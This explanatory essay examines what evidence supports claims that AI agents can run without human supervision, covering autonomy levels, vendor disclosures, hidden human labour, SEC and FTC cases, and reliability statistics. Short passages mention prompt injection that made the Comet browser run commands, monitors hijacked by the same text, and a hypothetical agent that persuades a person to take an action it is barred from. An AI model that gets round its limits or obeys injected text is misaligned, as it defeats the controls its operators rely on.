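# What evidence shows that an AI agent can run without human supervision

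## What it means to run an AI agent without supervision

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. The model is usually a large language model, like those behind chatbots. A chatbot that explains a shop's refund policy only produces text. If the same model is connected to the shop's order database and payment system, it can issue the refund, so a mistake may cost the shop money before anyone has checked the model's output. Companies sell agents as able to do such work without supervision, but their claims vary a good deal, and readers need to know what a company is claiming before they can judge whether the evidence supports it.

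Some of the variation comes from the word "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition in the research literature, and the two companies it quotes also differ. Anthropic defines an agent by whether a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes every agent unsupervised to some degree by definition, before anyone has tested it. The definition in the paragraph above deliberately leaves out supervision, so how closely people watch an agent is a separate fact about it. Users sometimes get that fact wrong. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over.

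### Forms of supervision

Supervision here means that a person approves the agent's actions beforehand, watches and can interrupt, or checks results before they take effect. Suppose an AI agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the request against the shop's refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to a clerk.

The shop's staff could approve each action before the agent takes it, such as issuing a $40 refund. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy works partly this way, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official guidance of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). CodeBuddy reads files freely, but by default it needs a person's permission before it edits a file, runs a shell command or makes a network request.

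Staff could instead watch the agent's actions as they happen, with a button to stop it. Payments then go out unless somebody objects in time, and IMDA warns that agents act too fast for overseers to catch every unauthorised action before it does harm. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests making agents time out periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them, so that they don't run unwatched for longer than anyone intended.

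An agent can also finish its work and have a person review the results before they are used. For example, a supervisor might check the day's refunds at five o'clock before the bank sends the money. Bank of Singapore uses agents this way to draft memos on where a customer's wealth comes from, and human reviewers validate each memo before the bank relies on it.

Auditors who review an agent's payments after the money has gone can recover some of it, get the agent fixed and estimate how often it errs, but they cannot prevent the mistakes they find. Shavit and colleagues therefore want actions that people review only afterwards to be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. An agent operates unattended if no person approves, watches or checks its actions before they take effect. By this definition, an agent is unattended whether an auditor samples its logs every fortnight or nobody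 ever looks at it, although most shops would much prefer the audited agent.

An agent monitored only by software is still running without supervision, though with an extra safeguard. Shavit and colleagues discuss using a second AI system to read the agent's reasoning and actions faster and more cheaply than a human could, but point out that malicious text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor. If the monitor alerts a clerk who can still stop the payment, the clerk is supervising the agent.

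The claim that an AI agent can run without supervision matters economically because much of the promised labour saving appears only when people stop checking its work. If a clerk takes four minutes to decide a refund and three to check the agent's decision, the agent saves one minute. Shavit and colleagues give an example from radiology. Software that classifies images might make a radiologist slightly more efficient, while software that compiled reports and questioned patients without supervision might free enough time to see many more patients. They present this as a possibility and give no measurements. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

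### The five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and cites the SAE levels of driving automation as a later example. For agents, it adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington. The essay names each level after the user's role.

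| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share | Edits the plan, does some tasks, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work; asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
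| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads logs; can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with an agent that has the same model, tools (web browsing, code execution and document writing) and computer at every level. The user always asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. Only the division of labour changes. At level 2, the user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. At level 5, the user sends the request and receives a finished report.

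An agent's autonomy level describes a design choice. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", and a developer can change that design in an afternoon. If the developer removes the approval step from the refund agent, it moves from level 4 to level 5. It decides refunds as well as it did before, but no one catches the bad decisions anymore. A very capable agent may therefore be at level 1, while a mediocre one may run at level 5 on a simple enough task.

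The level also doesn't determine whether a person is present. In the essay, the "user" can be another AI system, so a level 4 agent may get all its approvals from software and run unattended. A person who watches a level 5 agent, ready to switch it off, is supervising it. Even a level 4 agent with a human approver is unattended between approvals, which in the shop's case might cover nearly every refund.

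The essay blurs the line between design and measurement in one place, its proposal for autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical make-up and its environment, which fits the idea of autonomy as a design choice. But the essay also proposes a test that starts with the agent running without help and adds help in stages until the agent passes some threshold of accuracy. The agent's level would depend on how much help it needed, with level 5 for an agent that passes alone. A level assigned this way reflects what the agent can do, and if the threshold is 90%, a "level 5" agent may fail one task in ten. Readers therefore need to know which procedure produced a label to interpret it.

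### Capability, demonstrated reliability and bounded autonomy

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 100 old cases and the agent resolves 90. (All figures for this agent are invented.) The 90% measures capability, which is what an agent can do at least some of the time, usually reported as an average success rate. Auditors later draw 5,000 of the agent's live decisions at random and find 100 wrong, an error rate of 2%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. The shop now has evidence of demonstrated reliability, which is a failure rate measured, with its uncertainty, under conditions that represent the intended use. If the payment system also rejects any refund above $200 that comes from the agent, the agent has bounded autonomy, which is freedom to act within limits meant to cap the harm of any failure.

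None of these implies another. In the ten unresolved cases, the agent may have called in a clerk or paid a fraudster, and the trial result doesn't show which. The old cases selected for the trial may also differ greatly from the new ones the agent would receive. An agent can also be reliable without being very capable. If it handles only duplicate charges and passes everything else to a clerk, it might resolve a tenth of the cases and almost never make a mistake.

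A known error rate may still be high, and even a low one doesn't limit the size of a single error. Without a cap on refunds, an agent that is right 98% of the time could still refund a $40,000 business order to a stranger. A $200 cap prevents that, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying everyone who asks for up to $200.

At 200 requests a day, a limit of $200 per refund still allows $40,000 of wrong payments daily, so the shop would also want a limit on the day's total. Payment limits don't help customers whose valid claims the agent rejects. IMDA advises organisations to build limits into the system rather than write them into the agent's instructions, because a model may fail to follow an instruction, while a payment system that rejects large sums does so whatever the model produces. An agent can sometimes get around even a built-in limit. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that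 isn't allowed to take some action but can send email, and that persuades a person to take the action for it.

### What a testable claim has to state

For reliability in general there is a standard definition, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute, takes from the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723. A reliable item does what is required of it and does not fail, over a stated period and in stated conditions. Every part of that needs a value before anyone can measure anything, and unattended agents add a few parts of their own. Someone who claims that an agent can run unattended should state:

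- The task. "Customer service" is too wide to test; "deciding refund requests for orders under $200" is not.
- The operating conditions: who writes to the agent and in what language, which tools it has, which software version it runs. The Knight essay would have a certificate lapse when a developer changes the agent's tools or its environment, and a measured failure rate deserves the same suspicion after a change.
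- The duration, together with the number of cases that arrived in that time. Engineers quote failure rates per request or per hour of running. For an agent that acts when a customer writes in, the rate per request is the useful one.
- The permissions, including any caps and whether the system or only the prompt enforces them.
- What counts as a failure. Shavit and colleagues count both missing the objective and reaching it in an unsatisfactory or harmful way. The shop still has to decide whether handing an easy case to a clerk is a failure or merely a cost.
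- How often failures may occur and how severe they may be. In an example from the same white paper, a user asks for ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. One such purchase outweighs a great many wrong brands of cream cheese, so a bare failure rate is not enough.
- What the agent is up against: clerks working alone, say, or the same agent with a clerk checking it. The comparison can go either way. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay allows that where the material is too complex for the user to follow, human intervention may make the result worse.
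- Which people remain in the background, and what they do.

An agent described as fully automated can still have human supervision. Dayos, a Singapore software company, gave IMDA an account of the agent that handles its internal IT requests. Sixty per cent of the tickets, such as password resets and access requests, fall into a tier that Dayos describes as fully automated. Within that tier, the employee who raised the ticket confirms or rejects what the agent proposes, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of the agent's decisions every two weeks. Another 30% of tickets need an engineer's sign-off, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%. The automated tier saves engineers' time because none of them work on those tickets, but a company that also removed the employee's confirmation would be running a different system with an unknown error rate.

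The claim that an agent "runs on its own for days" could describe one that stayed online all weekend and refunded everyone who asked, one that decided four cases and then sat idle, or one that sent its hard questions to a clerk on call. Running time is still worth recording. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with its models, reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, is working autonomously for longer. This measures how long people let the agent continue, not whether its work was right. Tom Martin, a law professor who calls it "a dangerous misconception" to equate autonomy with reliability, gives a hypothetical example in *The AI Law Professor*, his column for Thomson Reuters. A law firm's research agent drafts hundreds of briefs over three months while ignoring the case law of certain jurisdictions, until a junior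 associate happens to notice. During those three months, the firm could have truthfully said that its agent was running on its own without a reported failure.

With invented numbers again, a version of the claim that somebody could prove wrong might read:

> For 30 days, version 3.2 of the agent will decide every refund request that US customers send in English for orders under $200, about 6,000 requests. It can read order records and issue refunds; the payment system blocks any refund above $200 and any day's total above $10,000. No person will approve, watch or check a decision before it takes effect. Two clerks will handle the cases that the agent passes on, at most 15% of the total, and will not otherwise step in. A decision fails if auditors, who do not know whether an agent or a clerk made it, judge that it pays or refuses a refund against the shop's written policy. At most 1 decision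 in 100 will fail, and at most 1 in 1,000 will wrongly cost the shop or a customer more than $100. Clerks fail on 2 in 100 requests of the same kinds.

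## What vendors claim and what they publish in support

A vendor's claim is usually short. Presto Automation, an American company that sells ordering systems to drive-through restaurants, has marketed a version of its product Presto Voice under the name Pure AI. According to the trade site Verdict Foodservice, Pure AI works without "humans-in-the-loop", the industry's term for people who help software finish a task, and passes an order to restaurant staff only when it cannot process the order itself. The claim names the task and the people who remain, but a restaurant owner who wanted to test it would also need to know what share of orders goes to staff, how many of the other orders are wrong, how many orders Presto counted, and how often employees make mistakes when they take orders. The description would fit software that passed nine in ten orders to staff, as well as software that never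 passed on an order and got one in three wrong.

Some vendors support their claims with a figure. In January 2023, Presto told investors that Presto Voice, its product for taking restaurant orders, had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%, according to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A non-intervention rate measures how often nobody steps in, so a wrong order that nobody notices counts as a success. The rate also depends on whose interventions the company counts. Presto counted those of restaurant staff but not those of the workers in the Philippines and India who were entering the orders that its own software took.

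Vendors also publish benchmark scores, security certificates and system cards, which describe a system and the tests its developer ran on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the fullest survey of this material. It records what the public could find out about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidates by running research queries through language models, then checked them against other lists of agents. To be included, an agent had to reach at least level 2 on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, pursue broad goals through several steps, change things in its environment and handle vague instructions. It also had to be significant, judged by search volume, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer's membership of certain safety initiatives.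 It had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming. The Index therefore excludes agents built only for specialist work, such as legal work, and agents that companies run only in-house. It includes Claude Code because that agent can do general tasks by writing code.

The team filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, covering the company behind the agent, its technical design, how much control users have, how it behaves towards websites, and its safety testing. Seven authors each filled in a fixed set of fields for every agent, and at least one other author reviewed each entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections. Twenty-three per cent replied in some form, but they made substantive comments on only four of the agents.

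The entries draw on documentation and on trying some products and demos, but not on tests of how the agents behaved, which limits what they can establish. For example, one requirement for entry is that an agent be "reliably capable" of at least three actions with tools on its own. Since nobody ran the agents repeatedly and counted failures, an agent met this requirement if its documentation and demos gave the impression that it was reliable.

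The autonomy ratings have the same basis. Chat assistants mostly rate between levels 1 and 3 because they act and then wait for the next message, but Perplexity's ranges from level 2 for its search assistant to level 5 for its Deep Research mode. Browser agents, which click and type their way through websites, mostly rate at level 4 or 5. Two of the five, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use, give the user no way to take part once a task has started. Business platforms get two ratings. The work is at level 1 or 2 while an employee designs an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, started by an incoming email or a database change with nobody present.

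A product's rating doesn't show whether a particular customer's agent runs unattended. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, lets businesses build agents on its Breeze platform. These agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically can work in the background without it. Customers who want to supervise their agents may find it difficult. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, and identified four autonomous agents with no documented way to do either. For 12 agents, they found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.

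Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, risk evaluation, internal safety tests, outside tests, benchmark results, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. These fields have 240 entries across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of them, and these gaps are unevenly spread.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
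| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platform | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The browser and business agents, which do the most without a person, thus have the least public information. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. The team found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Nine agents had capability benchmark scores.

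The AI Agent Index's website narrows the comparison to the 13 agents with what it calls frontier levels of autonomy. Its *Further Details* page reports that developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself, the product people actually run, for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The paper names the same four when it lists agents with their own system cards, but elsewhere it counts only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

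Makers of business platforms often treat safety as a matter of data security and legal compliance. They cite standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, under which auditors examine how a company protects information. HubSpot, for instance, says that a firm called PacketLabs tried to break into Breeze, but it gives no methods or results. Customers have good reason to care about such audits, but the audits cover access to customer data, and an agent can keep that data secure while still making mistakes such as sending customers the wrong invoices.

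### Tests of the model and tests of the agent

Many vendors build on a model from another company, and the model's developer may have published extensive tests of it. Those tests do not cover the agent, because the model is only one of its parts. To test the model behind the shop's refund agent, somebody might give it a customer's request, the order details and the refund policy, and check whether it reaches the right decision. The working agent has to find the order first, and it may open the record of another customer with the same name. If the payment system responds too slowly, the agent may treat the payment as failed and send it again. The model test could not have revealed either mistake, because it involved no database or payments. Staufer and colleagues make the general point that behaviour critical to safety arises from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, not just from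 the model's capabilities.

In 2025, security researchers found that malicious text on a web page could make the Comet browser carry out commands, an attack known as prompt injection. They also found that specially made web addresses could extract data from services the user had connected to the browser. The harm from such an attack depends on what the browser can access, which testers could not learn by talking to the model alone.

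The agent is harder to test because different companies control different parts of it. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer chooses the agent's tools, triggers and instructions. The customer cannot inspect the model and may use the agent in ways HubSpot could not foresee. Only one customer may have a given setup, in which case nobody else could have tested it.

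Tests of models are still useful to buyers. Almost all the agents in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so when testers find a weakness in one of these models, buyers have reason to look for it in every agent built on that model. A good result gives some reason for optimism about work that resembles the test, but very little about the tools and permissions that someone else added later.

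Even a published test of the whole agent may not measure what a buyer needs to know. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT Agent for compliance with its usage policies, resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, made-up facts, fairness, cyber capabilities, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Most of these tests concern misuse or dangerous abilities. A company that wants the agent to process expense claims overnight would also need to know how often it processes one wrongly, which even a thorough safety evaluation may not measure. So the four agents that stand out in the Index have a better safety record on paper, but that doesn't show that they can do a customer's task reliably.

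In the Index, Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they could confirm that something does not exist. A company may have tested its agent and kept the results private, or shown them only to large customers. The team read documentation in English and Mandarin, so it may have missed material in other languages, and it says that its sources may miss companies' internal evaluations. The 135 blanks mean that a buyer with only public documents has no evidence on those points, and it is up to the vendor to provide it. They don't show that vendors skipped the safety work. The entries date from 31 December 2025, and several of these products will have changed since.

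### People behind autonomous products

A product can look autonomous to the customer while people do part of the work out of sight. Meta has been testing this with Muse, its personal AI agent, which can telephone American businesses to book appointments, check stock and collect quotes from contractors. Internal company posts seen by Reuters revealed the test. According to *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, a September 2026 article by Shivam in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Meta gave half of its employees access to a "human concierge". When Muse could not manage a call, it could pass the request to a trained contractor, who rang the business and completed the request. One employee had complained that an insurance company kept hanging up on Muse after recognising an AI caller.

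According to one of the posts, a Meta vice-president reported that the human callers succeeded in 95% to 98% of tests, while the AI alone succeeded less often. If Meta advertised only the share of errands that Muse completes, which it has not done, that figure would combine human and AI calls and would rise whenever the company sent more calls to contractors. A spokesperson told Reuters that the test was meant to gather feedback before any public release, and that Meta would launch the feature only when it was ready and with the proper disclosures. Employees had raised privacy concerns, because a contractor who takes over a call may see information that the user meant for software.

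Google's Duplex system phoned restaurants to book tables. Google wrote in its research paper on Duplex that the system completed most of its tasks autonomously and could signal a human operator when it was stuck. In 2019, Google told The New York Times that a human caller began about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that a person had to intervene in 15% of the calls the AI began. About 64% of all calls (85% of the three-quarters that the AI began) therefore ran from beginning to end without human help. That is consistent with Google's claim of "most", but the 85% figure alone would overstate how much of the service was automatic. Duplex also had a narrow job. Google had to train it in depth for each kind of call, and experienced operators supervised it in real time in a new domain until it reached the required quality.

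Outsiders often have difficulty finding out how much of an agent's work is done by people. In November 2024, Perplexity launched a shopping service that placed orders with retailers on a user's behalf. When TechCrunch reporters used it to buy toothpaste, one order failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and another took eight hours. A spokesperson said that "human oversight providing occasional support" helped complete purchases on time and avoid buying the wrong thing. Perplexity did not disclose how often people intervened or whether they watched purchases as they happened. Without that information, customers can't tell whether the service was mostly automatic or mostly manual.

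Several newer companies are open about employing people. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, relaying a report by CNBC, describes three makers of personal assistants, Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo, that use human workers when their software cannot do a task reliably. Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo who now runs Dazzle, described a customer who wanted a new roof, a window repair and a glass tabletop. The AI mixed up the types of glass and began checking whether the tabletop would fit the window, until a worker noticed and took over. Wajo's workers make phone calls and solve the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Duckbill also sells access to its workers through a programming interface, which lets another company's software send tasks to them. A developer could therefore build an "agent" that relies on human labour without hiring anyone.

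Using people this way is not improper if customers know about it. Handing difficult cases to people is often sensible, and driverless-car companies keep remote staff for similar reasons. But their involvement changes what a success rate measures. A worker who catches the tabletop mistake before anyone orders the glass is supervising the agent. The contractor who makes Muse's phone call is doing the agent's job, so the call is not evidence of what Muse can do alone. To use a vendor's success rate as evidence for unattended operation, a buyer needs to know how many tasks people started, finished, corrected or checked, wherever those people work and whoever employs them.

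### The legal duty to have evidence

In the United States, a company that exaggerates what its AI can do alone may break the law even if it never meant to deceive anyone. The SEC's January 2025 order against Presto is an example. Presto had agreed to settle without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested at a trial.

The SEC found that Presto had claimed in five registration statements, filed between October 2022 and May 2023, that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. The first version of the company's own technology, which reached restaurants in September 2022, turned a customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers abroad. They had to enter every order, and the software then read a confirmation back to the customer. Presto began testing a more advanced version at selected restaurants in June 2023, but people still had to enter about 70% of its orders.

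Presto executives knew that their terms were misleading. One warned colleagues in October 2022 that the term "automation rate" implied that no one was supervising. Another objected in January 2023 that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto publicly explained that its rates left out the off-site workers only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In December 2023, it also disclosed that, even by that measure, restaurants using its own technology had an average non-intervention rate of 85%, and only certain locations reached 95%.

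Before September 2022, all of Presto's units in commercial use ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, and Presto was already claiming that they eliminated human order taking. In its order, the SEC found that Presto lacked "an adequate basis" for this claim because it did not know in detail what the technology could do or how many people supported it. The SEC did not determine how much human help Hi Auto's system needed. Presto had also passed on Hi Auto's performance figures without verifying them or telling investors where they came from. Companies that sell agents built on other firms' technology are in much the same position, and a supplier's assurance may not be enough to support their claims either.

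The SEC found that Presto had violated Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids companies to raise money through untrue or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors. A company can violate this section through negligence alone. The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations and imposed no fine. It said it had taken into account the company's finances and the corrections Presto had made.

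The case of Nate, a shopping app, is more serious and still undecided. The app promised to complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap. In April 2025, prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that the app could do this "without human intervention" except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million. The indictment alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent", that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the rate. The SEC makes similar allegations in a parallel civil case, summarised in its release *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a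 Albert Saniger* (2025), and also alleges that fewer purchases succeeded than Saniger told investors.

Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites a less extreme figure from a 2022 press investigation, whose sources said that people manually handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions in 2021. The prosecutors allege that Nate also built simple bots late that year, and part of the gap may come from whether purchases by those bots count as automated. Even at 60%, people would have handled far more than the unusual cases.

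Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a June law firm briefing, reports that the criminal case has a status conference on 5 November 2026. The firm calls it the first case over statements about AI to move towards trial, since companies settled the earlier ones without admitting or denying anything. A verdict would give the first real indication of how far liability for such statements extends.

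Other 2026 cases have less to do with autonomy. Quinn Emanuel mentions an April indictment of officers at a company that claimed to sell AI-driven business automation, but the alleged falsehoods concern its finances. Financial Express' *Who is Nathan Fuller?* describes a civil complaint in which the SEC alleges that a Texas man raised about $12.3 million for AI trading bots that lacked the advertised abilities. The SEC also accuses him of taking at least $6.2 million for himself, so the software is a fairly small part of the alleged fraud.

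The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000, and the final order of 2025 forbids it to advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC also sued Air AI, which sells AI phone agents, in August 2025, but those allegations centred on promises of earnings and refunds.

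Quinn Emanuel advises companies to have a reasonable basis for claims about their AI, and to take particular care with concrete figures that can be checked. A company can follow this advice by collecting better evidence, or by replacing figures with the word "autonomous", which is harder to disprove but less useful to a buyer. The Presto and Nate cases also relied on internal records (Presto's messages and the alleged contents of Nate's dashboard), which investigators can demand but customers ordinarily cannot. A customer can, however, require the vendor to state in the contract how many tasks involve human work, and keep the right to audit that number.

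## How much failure-free running a reliability claim needs

A buyer who can audit a vendor's figures still has to decide how many tasks to check. Suppose auditors check 100 decisions by the shop's refund agent and find no mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on average once in 200 requests would have about a 61% chance of the same result, so the auditors can hardly tell it from a perfect agent.

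### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one run, and assume that the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the odds for another. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

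(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 100 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, and after 300 it is 1%. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs, or 15 days at the shop's 200 requests a day. After 20 flawless demonstrations in a sales meeting, a buyer can rule out only failure rates above about 14%, slightly lower than the 15% the approximation gives.

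A single failure raises the number of runs needed. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1), which falls to 5% when np is about 4.74. The claim of one failure in 1,000 runs then needs about 4,740 runs if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail. The tester has to keep the failures in the count, because a tester who starts again from zero after each one will eventually record 3,000 clean runs in a row, even with an agent that fails once in 500.

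The testable claim for the refund agent included a promise that at most 1 decision in 1,000 would wrongly cost somebody more than $100. In a month with 6,000 requests, clerks handle up to 15%, so the agent makes at least 5,100 decisions. If auditors check all of them, they can find one such mistake and still have enough evidence to support the promise, but two would be too many.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the "95%" describes how hard the test is to pass. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would produce a failure-free record at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the agent is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

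### Errors in long tasks

An agent may take many steps in one run. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, the task has 100 steps, and any mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to make no more than about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Recovering from mistakes raises the completion rate considerably. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step and completes 61% of the tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes 90%. However, an agent is more likely to notice a mistake that produces an error message than one that looks like success. Some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong person, are hard to reverse even when the agent notices them.

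The 37% also depends on mistakes being spread evenly across tasks. If the agent instead gets every step wrong in one task out of 100 and every step right in the others, its success rate is 99% both per step and per task. Converting a step-level figure into a task-level one therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. He measured a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it and assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, however far it has got. An agent's success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

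S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Setting S(t) equal to a required probability q and solving for t gives the longest task the agent completes with that probability, t = H × log₂(1/q). The table applies this formula to an invented agent with an H of 10 hours.

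| Required success rate | Longest task as a share of H | Longest task if H is 10 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

So an agent that can do a day's work half the time may reach 99.9% reliability, or one failure in 1,000, only on tasks that take a person under a minute. Beyond 99%, each additional nine makes the longest task the agent can do at that reliability ten times shorter.

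Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that measures agents' time horizons, the lengths of task they complete at given success rates. The constant-hazard curve fitted the results of METR's 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For the best agent in the data it was a quarter, a difference Ord attributed to noise. To explain the constant-hazard pattern, he suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task.

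People seem to follow a different curve. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and at least 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would have been far lower. People may be better at correcting mistakes, but the data also combine people of different ability, which by itself would flatten the curve.

Ord has since changed his mind about agents too. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026; not the Zhao of the 2020 paper) quotes Ord's later conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life", because the hazard seems to fall as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao argues that curves of success against task length cannot establish that the hazard falls either. An agent could have a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its hazard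 would be constant within each task, but its average success rate would drop by 28% between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, and by only 7% between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks, because nearly all its successes at those lengths would come from the easier kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations, because they show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Ruiqi Zhao applied this idea to METR's data. In one release, the results for five leading models counted against a falling hazard, but this conclusion relied on assumptions that the data could not verify. In a later release, the answer depended on the source of the human completion times. Settling the matter would take experiments that vary the length of the same task.

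The dispute matters to anyone who extrapolates from a 50% horizon, because for a given horizon H, a falling hazard means that more of the failures happen on short tasks. Other analysts have fitted Weibull curves, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and a κ below 1 describes a falling hazard. Ruiqi Zhao cites fits by Hamilton with κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. With κ at 0.6, the 99% horizon of the ten-hour agent would be about 31 seconds, compared with 8.7 minutes under a constant hazard. Neither curve can replace running the agent many times on tasks of the length the buyer has in mind.

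### Why 3,000 runs may count for less

Testers often have a few hundred tasks and run the agent several times on each. Repeated runs of the same task tend to end the same way, since an agent that misreads an ambiguous sentence in a refund policy once will probably misread it again. Ruiqi Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

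Suppose a tester runs 300 tasks 10 times each, and the correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical results. Correlation multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation. Here that factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 3,000/5.5, or 545, independent runs. If none of the runs failed, the rule of three would support a claim of about one failure in 180 runs, rather than the one in 1,000 that 3,000 independent runs would support.

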